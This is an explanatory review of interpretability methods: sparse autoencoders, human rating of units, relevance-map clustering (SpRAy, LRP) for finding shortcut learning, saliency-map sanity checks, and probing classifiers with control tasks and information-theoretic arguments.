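# Automated methods for finding what a neural network has learned, and how they compare with human raters

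## What a trained network has learned, and how people have judged it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs match the desired ones closely enough. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but not what the network learns from them, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a network has learned.

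People usually check a trained network by measuring its accuracy on test examples it was not trained on. High accuracy is good evidence that the network gives right answers on inputs like those in the test, but poor evidence about how it reaches them. If the network relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer, it will score well while the two occur together and fail when they no longer do, possibly without warning.

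The standard illustration is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof and appeared to read, spell and tell the date. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described a series of tests that changed one condition at a time. When experimenters held up cards with numerals on them, Hans gave the right answer in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner knew the numeral, but in only 8% of 49 tests if nobody present could see the card. When fitted with large blinders, he was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made involuntarily when the taps reached the number they expected.

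Neither more correct answers under the usual conditions nor a careless experiment would have revealed that the horse Hans relied on visual cues from his questioner. The blinders von Osten first supplied were too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans answered 72% of those doubtful cases correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual cue.

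There are many similar cases among neural networks. One image classifier recognised horses by a line of text on the photographs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of the hide than by the shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. An unexpected method can also be sound. The paper describes a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

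### Activations, units, features and latents

When a network processes an input, each part of the network produces a number or a list of numbers, called an activation. A unit is a part that researchers examine on its own. In a language model, a unit is often a neuron. In an image network, it is often a channel, which responds to the same pattern at every position in the image. A feature is a property of the input or output that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in Hebrew".

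It would be convenient if every feature had a neuron to itself. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the network meets three kinds of text, with these (invented) activations:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal prose | 2.0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
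| DNA sequence | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Hebrew | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Someone who studied neuron 2 alone would find it active on both DNA and Hebrew and would struggle to name it. But the layer still distinguishes the two, because the pair of numbers is different for each kind of text. The two neurons carry three features, each corresponding to a direction in their plane: (1, 0) for legal prose, (0, 1) for DNA and (0.6, 0.8) for Hebrew.

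According to the superposition hypothesis, real networks do this on a large scale, representing far more features than they have neurons. This works because any one input contains only a few of the features. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as unproven for large language models, and they cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

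A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo the packing. It is a second, smaller network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of entries, the latents, most of which are zero for any given input. The decoder assigns a fixed direction to each latent and adds up the directions of the active ones, in proportion to their values, to rebuild the original activation. In the basic version, training minimises

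$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt version, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the price of using latents.

The right-hand columns of the table give the outcome for the toy layer. The decoder could rebuild the Hebrew activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly from either 1.2 of latent A and 1.6 of latent B, or 2 of latent C, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The first term is zero either way, but the second is 2.8λ for the mixture and 2λ for latent C alone, so training favours C. The encoder can obtain C by computing 2.5 × neuron 1 + 2.5 × neuron 2 − 5 and replacing any negative result with zero, which gives 2 for Hebrew and 0 for the other two.

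The separate word "latent" is useful because the objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few entries but does not require an entry to match a feature. A latent is therefore only a candidate feature, and there is evidence that many latents do not match features. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Which latents an SAE learns also depends partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed in their random starting point and found latents in one that had no close counterpart in another. Some of these unmatched latents still had descriptions that predicted their activity well, which suggests that a latent can be easy to describe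 without being one of the network's basic parts.

Single neurons can still be useful units to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in one type of language-model layer were as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE latents. Current methods work on both neurons and latents.

### How people rate units

The oldest way to find out what a unit responds to is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and have a person say what they have in common. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of its authors examined 30 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. They looked at each latent's 20 strongest examples, a sample of weaker ones and an estimate of which output words the latent promotes, and decided whether it had a clear explanation. They expected that they would sometimes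 give a confident label to a polysemantic latent and sometimes miss a pattern that was too abstract to spot this way.

Raters who know which method produced a latent may also favour their own method. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore showed raters the latents in random order and hid their source, apart from one slip in the procedure. Raters wrote an explanation if they could find one and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether the latent was interpretable. Five people rated 150 latents from one language model, and seven rated 192 from another. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) repeated the study with five raters, who saw examples from the whole range of activation. They rated the three SAE designs about equally interpretable.

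In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers did the same job on a finer scale, describing each unit and scoring its interpretability from 0 to 100. Neurons that the network used for grammatical agreement averaged 30.2, while SAE latents used for the same task averaged 62.3 and randomly chosen latents averaged 52.8. Ratings like these are the human evidence for the field's move from neurons to latents.

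Sometimes the description already exists, often because a language model wrote it, and a person only judges it. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated how plausible such descriptions were for 40 latents. Their ratings were within one point of each other 92.5% of the time. They agreed 70% of the time when they had to label the type of relation involved.

A description can sound plausible and still be wrong about what activates a unit, so plausibility is a weak standard. Prediction tasks are stricter because they have a correct answer. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a channel in an image network and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. People were right 92% of the time when the references were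 natural photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images that a program had optimised to activate the channel as strongly as possible. Guessing would give 50%. Experts did no better than lay participants. People's impressions of how interpretable the synthetic images were varied widely, which is a reason to rely on measured accuracy instead.

The task is easy to adapt. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators read a description of a latent and chose which of two texts with similar meanings would activate it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), participants saw two copies of an image, each with a different patch covered, and judged which cover would change the unit's activation less. They had to know which part of the image the unit depends on, so recognising a resemblance was not enough.

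Most of these results are limited by their reliance on extreme examples. Borowski and colleagues chose such examples deliberately, to find out how well people could do at best. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, then made the task slightly harder on two networks by drawing the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activation rather than the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. The drop was milder for language models. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people tried to spot the one text that didn't belong with the others, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They were right 78% of the time when the texts came from the top of a latent's range and 65% overall. A label based on the 20 strongest examples may therefore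 describe only those examples.

Human rating also takes a lot of labour. For *C²R* (2026), three annotators each made 450 predictions to assess 30 latents, or 15 per latent. At that rate, an SAE with 32,768 latents, which is a modest size, would need about 490,000 predictions from each annotator. For image networks, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their task on all of the roughly 7,000 units in one small network would cost about $25,000. They also excluded 57,310 of more than 130,000 responses, mostly because the workers had failed quality checks. *Sparse Feature Circuits* acknowledges that its choice of annotators influenced its scores. These problems are why researchers have tried to automate the work. They also mean that the human scores researchers use to check the automated methods are small, noisy samples.

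### Present, used, understood

Saying that a network "has learned" a feature can mean that its activations contain the information, that the network uses the information to produce its output, or that a person can understand what the network represents. People often take evidence for one of these as evidence for another, but the methods for testing them differ.

Presence is the easiest to establish. An investigator collects activations for inputs with and without some property and trains a small model to tell them apart. In the toy layer, the sum 2.5 × neuron 1 + 2.5 × neuron 2 − 5 is above zero only for Hebrew, so it would pass this test perfectly. But the later layers might not use that sum, just as Clever Hans could have a numeral in front of him without using it to answer. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this kind of test finds correlations in the activations, not causes of the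 output.

To learn whether the network uses the information, the investigator has to intervene, which means changing something and watching the output, as Pfungst did with the blinders. One kind of intervention, ablation, removes a part or direction of the network or replaces it with a neutral value. In the toy case, the investigator would remove the Hebrew direction from the activations and see whether the network could still continue a Hebrew sentence. Circuit tracing extends the idea to a whole chain of steps by looking for the subset of parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. Relevance maps score each part of an input by its contribution to one decision. They are also meant to show what the network uses, but they often rely on an estimate rather than an actual change, and different methods can give different maps for the same decision. Even a successful intervention has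 limits. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that makes a language model refuse requests more or less often. The direction clearly affects refusal, but the model may represent refusal elsewhere too.

Human ratings measure whether a person can understand a feature. The automated counterpart uses a language model, called the explainer, to describe a unit, and a model called the scorer to test how well the description predicts the unit's behaviour. A unit with a high score may not matter to the output, and Borowski and colleagues cite work suggesting that easily understood units may even matter less than others. A unit may also be meaningful despite a low score. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable piece of information that need not have a natural human description, and the network that did addition with waves was using a real method before anyone could describe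 it.

The word "probe" can blur these distinctions because it has both a narrow and a broad meaning. In much of the literature, it means a probing classifier, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, which tests whether the property is present in them. In the broad sense, an automated probe is any computed test of what a network has learned that does not need a human to rate each case. This includes probing classifiers, as well as ablations, relevance maps and explainer–scorer pairs when a program runs them.

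## Sorting a model's decisions by what they rest on

Training a probing classifier or ablating part of a network requires a hypothesis, because the investigator has to choose which property or part to test. Someone who has just trained a network that scores well may not have one. They can start by computing which parts of the input each decision depended on, for hundreds or thousands of decisions, and having a program group the results. Decisions made on similar grounds should end up together, and an unexpected group suggests a hypothesis to test.

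Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced this procedure as Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. SpRAy starts from relevance maps, which they made with an existing method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

### Sharing out a score

An image classifier computes a score for each class, for example 8 for "horse". LRP divides that score among the pixels so that the shares add up to it:

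$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score for the image $x$, and $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$. A positive $R_p$ counts in favour of the class and a negative one counts against it.

The calculation starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

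The contribution $z_{ij}$ of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is usually the activation of $i$ multiplied by the weight of the connection. Suppose the "horse" output has a relevance of 8 and two neurons feed it, with contributions of 3 and 1. The neuron that contributed 3 gets 3/4 × 8 = 6, and the other gets 1/4 × 8 = 2. If a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from each. The total is still 8 when the calculation reaches the pixels.

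The same rule can produce very large shares when contributions have opposite signs. Contributions of 3 and −1 get shares of 12 and −4, but contributions of 3 and −2.9 get 240 and −232, because the denominator is close to zero. Several variants of the rule address this. One adds a small number to the denominator. Another ignores negative contributions, so 3 and −1 get shares of 8 and 0. For their neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a variant that treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives them fixed weights of 2 and −1, so the shares are 16 and −8. All three pairs of shares for 3 and −1 add up to 8, so the conservation equation can't be used to determine which map is right, and the choice of rule is one of the investigator's assumptions.

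An older kind of map uses the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared gradient maps with LRP maps for a network that played the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The gradient was strongest near the ball, where moving the ball would have changed the network's prediction most, while the LRP relevance was on the ball itself. As training went on, LRP relevance also built up on the tunnels that the network had learned to dig through the wall, but the gradient maps never highlighted them.

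### Grouping the maps

Reading relevance maps one by one is slow, and it can mislead. If a network relies on a watermark that only some images have, its maps for all the other images may look perfectly sensible. SpRAy compares the maps for a whole class in five steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image in the class and shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 × 20 squares, adding up the relevance within each square, and got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
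2. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to the few maps most like it. They set the number of neighbours to the logarithm of the number of images.
3. Compute the graph's eigenvalues and look for a gap between small ones and larger ones, which indicates how many groups there are.
4. Assign each map to a group with a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Look at the images and maps in each group, usually with the help of a two-dimensional plot that places similar maps close together.

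The eigenvalues in step 3 belong to a matrix called the graph Laplacian,

$$L = D - W$$

where $W$ lists the strength of the link between every pair of maps, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each map's total link strength. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Take four maps, A to D, with one link of strength 1 between A and B and another between C and D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between B and C changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large gap after the second still points to two groups. The eigenvector for 0.1 has one sign for A and B and the opposite sign for C and D, which is how the clustering algorithm can tell them apart.

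### Horses and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers of everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image statistically and applies a linear model to the summary. Their average precision for recognising horses was almost the same, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

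The network's maps for horses formed one large group, while the Fisher vector classifier's split into four. In one group the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. In the other two it was on a source tag, a line of text naming the website the photograph came from. These two were separate only because one contained upright photographs and the other wide ones. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag.

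Editing the photographs confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a photograph of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier changed its answer to "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

The researchers already knew about the tag from reading individual maps, so this case shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. The "aeroplane" class is better evidence that it can find a new one. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded photographs by repeating the pixels at the edge. For most aeroplanes, this added strips of plain blue sky. SpRAy separated a small group of aeroplane images whose relevance fell on these strips. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting the network's maps by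 hand for all 20 classes of the benchmark.

To check the finding, the researchers made the images square in other ways. Cropping the pictures, mirroring their edges, and filling the strips with a random colour or with noise all lowered the average "aeroplane" score for aeroplane photographs, and noise lowered it most. Adding plain sky-coloured strips to photographs of other things raised their "aeroplane" score, and strips at the top and bottom had more effect than strips at the sides. The padding was only part of what the network used, since most of the relevance in its aeroplane maps was on the aeroplanes.

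The relevance maps indicate that only the Fisher vector classifier relied on hurdles, while the neural network responded to the horse and the rider's knees. Comparing accuracy on different kinds of image would not have distinguished the two classifiers as well, because both did better on horse photographs with hurdles in them. Those photographs also gave a clear frontal view of a horse in mid-jump, which would explain why the neural network did better on them.

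### What the program leaves to a person

Lapuschkin and colleagues call SpRAy semi-automated because the program groups similar maps, but a person has to work out what the maps in a group have in common and decide whether the network should be using it. That decision depends on what the network is for, which the maps don't show. In the same study, a network playing a pinball video game scored without using the flippers, by nudging the table gently enough to avoid a penalty. This strategy is good for getting a high score in the video game but useless on a real pinball machine.

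A person also had to read the eigenvalues for each class, which is manageable for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated this step with a score that ranks classes by how cleanly their maps fall into groups:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

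$\mathbb{K}$ is a set of alternative clusterings of the same maps, for example into 2, 3 or 32 groups. $R(C)$ measures how far apart the groups in clustering $C$ are, relative to the spread within them. An investigator can then start with the classes that have the highest $\tau$.

Several of the classes they examined had shortcuts. Many images of garbage trucks had the same watermark. The "carton" class had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters in the corner. In the class for stoles, a kind of shawl, one group of images showed shop mannequins, and much of the relevance was on the mannequin's head.

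To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues checked by eye the 20 classes with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign that a class contained a suspicious pattern. In the other two sets, $\tau$ was almost useless, and some classes with very low scores had suspicious patterns too. A high score is therefore a good reason to inspect a class, but low-scoring classes can't be assumed to be free of such patterns.

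A distinct group may also be harmless. For swimming trunks, the two groups that stood out most were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third, bare male torsos, looked like a shortcut. A watermark can also be marked as relevant without having much influence. When the researchers added the garbage-truck watermark to all their test images, accuracy barely fell, but it collapsed when they added the jigsaw pattern found in images of jigsaw puzzles.

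The swimming-trunks groups separated best when the researchers clustered relevance at an intermediate layer of the network, while simple patterns such as borders and watermarks tended to separate best at the pixels. An investigator who doesn't know what kind of shortcut to expect therefore has to try several layers.

Looking for unusual activations instead of using relevance maps can fail when the images are correctly labelled. Anders and colleagues tried this with a method designed to detect backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker plants in training images along with a false label. When they put a small grey patch on images of various things and relabelled them all "airplane", the method picked out those images perfectly. When they put the same patch on a quarter of the real aeroplane images, it did hardly better than chance, because those images still showed aeroplanes and so did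 not look out of place among the others with that label.

### Tests with known answers

SpRAy's successes on real photographs don't show how many shortcuts it misses, because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts. Researchers can measure this by planting shortcuts themselves. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each time colouring 20% of the images of one digit. The coloured images separated clearly for six of the ten digits. Some of the other networks seemed hardly to have learned the colour, but SpRAy missed the shortcut in the network trained with coloured 8s. That network often mistook other coloured digits for an 8, yet the separation score for that class was close to zero.

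Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran a harder test on five image datasets in which an irrelevant property usually accompanied the right answer. In most versions, only 10 of 1,000 images combined a given class with the "wrong" value of that property. They used SpRAy to label each image by the property and compared these labels with the true ones. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the groups of images, for the versions in which they could label both classes.

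| What the network should detect | Irrelevant property | Accuracy of SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 82–100% |
| Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 20–99% |
| Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 65–100% |
| Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 63–97% |
| Whether a person is blond | Gender | No usable groups |

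The 20% in the second row refers to unsmiling people with an opaque watermark. There were 10 such images, but SpRAy put 30 in that group, and only 6 of those belonged there. Watermarks were easier to find in the earlier studies, probably because an image either had one or didn't, and far more images had one. Here every image had a watermark and only its opacity varied.

Even these results needed a lot of human help. Standard clustering algorithms almost never found usable groups, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size, so Delzer and Bender drew boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. They also tried many layers and settings, and they knew what they were looking for. They doubt that someone who didn't know about the irrelevant property could have got the same results, which is a serious problem because the procedure is meant for investigators with no hypothesis.

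Some of the failures might still have been useful discoveries for such an investigator. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped samples by a black bar that covered part of a few pictures, all of healthy tissue. In the portraits, it often grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these as failures because they were looking for the hospital's colour cast and for gender, and they had no labels for checking whether the networks used the bar or the background.

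Researchers still use the procedure on problems where the shortcut is unknown. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied it to classifiers of brain scans. It clustered both the scans and their relevance maps, then averaged the maps in each group. Averaging makes it easier to see where a group's relevance lies, but someone who knows brain anatomy still has to judge whether that region should matter.

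### Do the maps depend on the network?

Sorting decisions this way assumes that a relevance map reflects what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested that assumption for several kinds of map, though not for LRP directly. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't show what the trained network learned.

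When the researchers randomised the network's layers, plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from the GradCAM method. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not change however many layers they randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

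In maps that multiply each pixel's value by its gradient, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signs were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random, so areas that had counted for the class might now count against it. The outline survived because the calculation includes the pixel values, which show the object's shape whatever the weights are. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

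In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. These networks could only guess on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

The result matters for LRP because the version that adds a small number to the denominator is equivalent to multiplying pixel values by gradients in one common type of network, provided the network has no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input). Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different variant for their neural network, but other variants can also have problems. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) cites an analysis which found that maps made by passing relevance backwards lose their connection, under certain conditions, to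 the particular task they are meant to explain.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, any map that follows its edges will look right, whether the network is trained or random. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Maps from the trained network picked out that object, and maps from the random network did not. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this test. The paper accepts the original tests' principle that a map which doesn't depend on the network is useless for explaining it, but objects to rejecting a method because of a test in which the picture itself could make the two networks' maps look alike.

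The horse photographs give some evidence that SpRAy's maps reflect more than the pictures, because the two classifiers' maps fell into different groups. But Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two classifiers, which could account for some of the difference. The edited photographs are stronger evidence, because adding a source tag to a picture of a car changed the classifier's answer, and that result doesn't depend on any relevance map.

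Maps that look convincing do not reliably sort well. Delzer and Bender found that easy-to-read maps of faces often produced useless groups, while less readable maps of the synthetic squares produced very good ones. Sorting seemed to depend on whether the maps were consistent within a group and different between groups. An investigator can run the randomisation test on the network under study, preferably with several objects in each picture, and can edit images to check any suspicious-looking group. Neither step will reveal a shortcut if the images that involve it never formed a group.

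## Testing whether a network's activations carry a feature

To test for a feature they can already name, researchers usually train a probing classifier to predict it from the network's activations while keeping the network fixed. Barez and colleagues date the method's most productive years to 2016–2019, when researchers used it to test whether, for example, sentence length or a word's grammatical category could be predicted from a layer's activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviewed this work and found that researchers had taken a high score as evidence of several different things, often without defining them. Interpreting the score is harder than training the classifier, which is a simple procedure.

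### Training the classifier

The investigator collects inputs, labels each one for the property, runs the network on them and stores the activations from one layer. In a language model, each layer produces a separate activation for every token (a word or part of a word), so the investigator also has to choose which token's activation to use.

The standard classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability that the property is present:

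$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

In the toy layer described earlier, the activations were (2, 0) for legal prose, (0, 2) for DNA and (1.2, 1.6) for Hebrew. With weights of 5 and 5 and a constant of −12, the total is 2 for Hebrew and −2 for the other two, so the classifier gives probabilities of Hebrew of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.12. Training finds such weights by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

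where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The first part is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The second part penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the classifier to fit accidents of the training examples.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) applied this method to two language models and 25 sets of problems. They had each model write out its reasoning, took the activation at every token, and inserted it into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the second run gave the right answer, so a program could do all the labelling.

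The researchers held out whole questions for testing, because activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Splitting them between the training and test sets could have let the classifier score well by recognising the question. They divided the questions into five groups, scored each group with a classifier trained on the other four, and chose the penalty $\alpha$ using only the training groups. Only 17% of the insertions worked in one model, so they discarded enough failures to balance the training data but left the test data in its natural proportions.

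Accuracy is a poor measure when classes are this unequal, since a classifier that always predicted failure would be right 83% of the time. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead reported the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their classifiers averaged 0.84 for one model and 0.80 for the other.

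The result can depend heavily on which position the activation is taken from. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) studied a model that reads an image and produces some intermediate vectors before answering a multiple-choice question. In the basic version, a classifier predicted the answer with 69.1% accuracy from the activation that the model converts into its answer, but with only 32.5% accuracy from the intermediate vector the model had just fed back to itself. The choice of layer matters too, and trying every layer and reporting the best test score overstates the result. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) avoided this by choosing the layer using only the training data.

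To judge whether a score is high or low, such as Belinkov's example of 87.8%, an investigator also needs something to compare it with. One baseline is a classifier that always predicts the most common label. Another is a classifier that uses only the input text, or word vectors that don't change with the sentence. A third uses activations from a copy of the network with random weights, and it often scores surprisingly well because those activations still carry a lot of information about the input. For an upper limit, the investigator can train a separate, unrestricted model to predict the property from the input.

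### Has the classifier learned the task itself?

The classifier is trained on the right answers, so a high score might reflect what it learned from them rather than how the network organises information. For example, if an activation identifies the word being processed, the classifier could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, even if the activation doesn't encode the word's part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how well the classifier can memorise. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and uses that label wherever the word occurs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied the same procedure to part-of-speech tags: "walk" might become an adjective in every sentence, whatever its role. The network can't have learned these labels, so the classifier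 has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose one classifier scores 92% on the real task and 85% on the control, while another scores 90% and 60%. The first is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it is weaker evidence that the network encodes the property, because it does almost as well on labels that have nothing to do with the property. Its selectivity is 7 points, compared with 30 for the second. However, the control score does not measure how much of the real score came from memorising, because a classifier that can memorise might not do so when the activations provide an easier way to predict the label.

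Hewitt and Liang tested several classifiers on ELMo, an early language model, using 45 part-of-speech tags. These are their results for its first layer:

| Classifier | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

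The linear classifier was almost as accurate as the larger ones on the real task but much worse at memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units helped keep the larger classifiers simple, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, even though it was the most popular method for doing so.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). On an untrained version of the network that took ELMo's word vectors as input, the classifier had 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6, so by accuracy alone the second layer was hardly better than an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a classifier that does well there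 must rely more on something the network learned.

Control tasks of this kind work best for properties of single words. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to design one for a property of a whole sentence. Even for words, some of the control accuracy may come from the activations rather than the classifier, because activations that make a word easy to identify also make its random label easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which used prompting to extract the tags, found 74.48% accuracy on a control task, only 19.80 points below the accuracy on the real one. This gave prompting the worst selectivity of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that all control accuracy comes from the classifier.

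### The case for the best classifier

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple classifiers. If the question is how much information about a property $T$ the activations $R$ contain, the natural measure is mutual information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a classifier $q$ gives an upper limit on it, its average cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, which leads to

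$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy $H(T)$ of English part-of-speech tags at 3.61 bits. Their best classifier reduced this uncertainty to 0.23 bits using activations from BERT, another language model, so the activations carry at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A worse classifier would have given a lower estimate without changing what the activations contain, so the investigator should use the best one available, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between learning the task and showing that the activations encode the property.

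Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but the control task always gives it the same label. A lookup table of words would therefore solve the control task almost perfectly, so choosing classifiers by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

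Hewitt and Liang's larger classifier often labeled singular names as plural, as with "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", and they suspected it was combining cues in a way the network did not. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the larger classifier was more accurate overall, so using the simpler one would lead to more misinterpretations.

One proposed comparison uses a control function, which replaces each activation with something simpler, such as a word vector that ignores context. The gain is the extra information about the feature in the full activation. For part-of-speech tags, the estimated gain was only 0.16 bits in English and was positive in only five of eleven languages. The true gain can't be negative, because the activation also identifies the word. The negative estimates arose because the classifiers couldn't learn everything from limited data. Belinkov cites later work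 which found that control functions and control tasks give almost equivalent results in practice.

This argument undermines the original question of how much information about grammar the activations contain. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much of this information as the sentence does. Researchers using a perfect classifier would then learn something about the language but nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that researchers should study how easily the information can be extracted, but they don't define ease of extraction.

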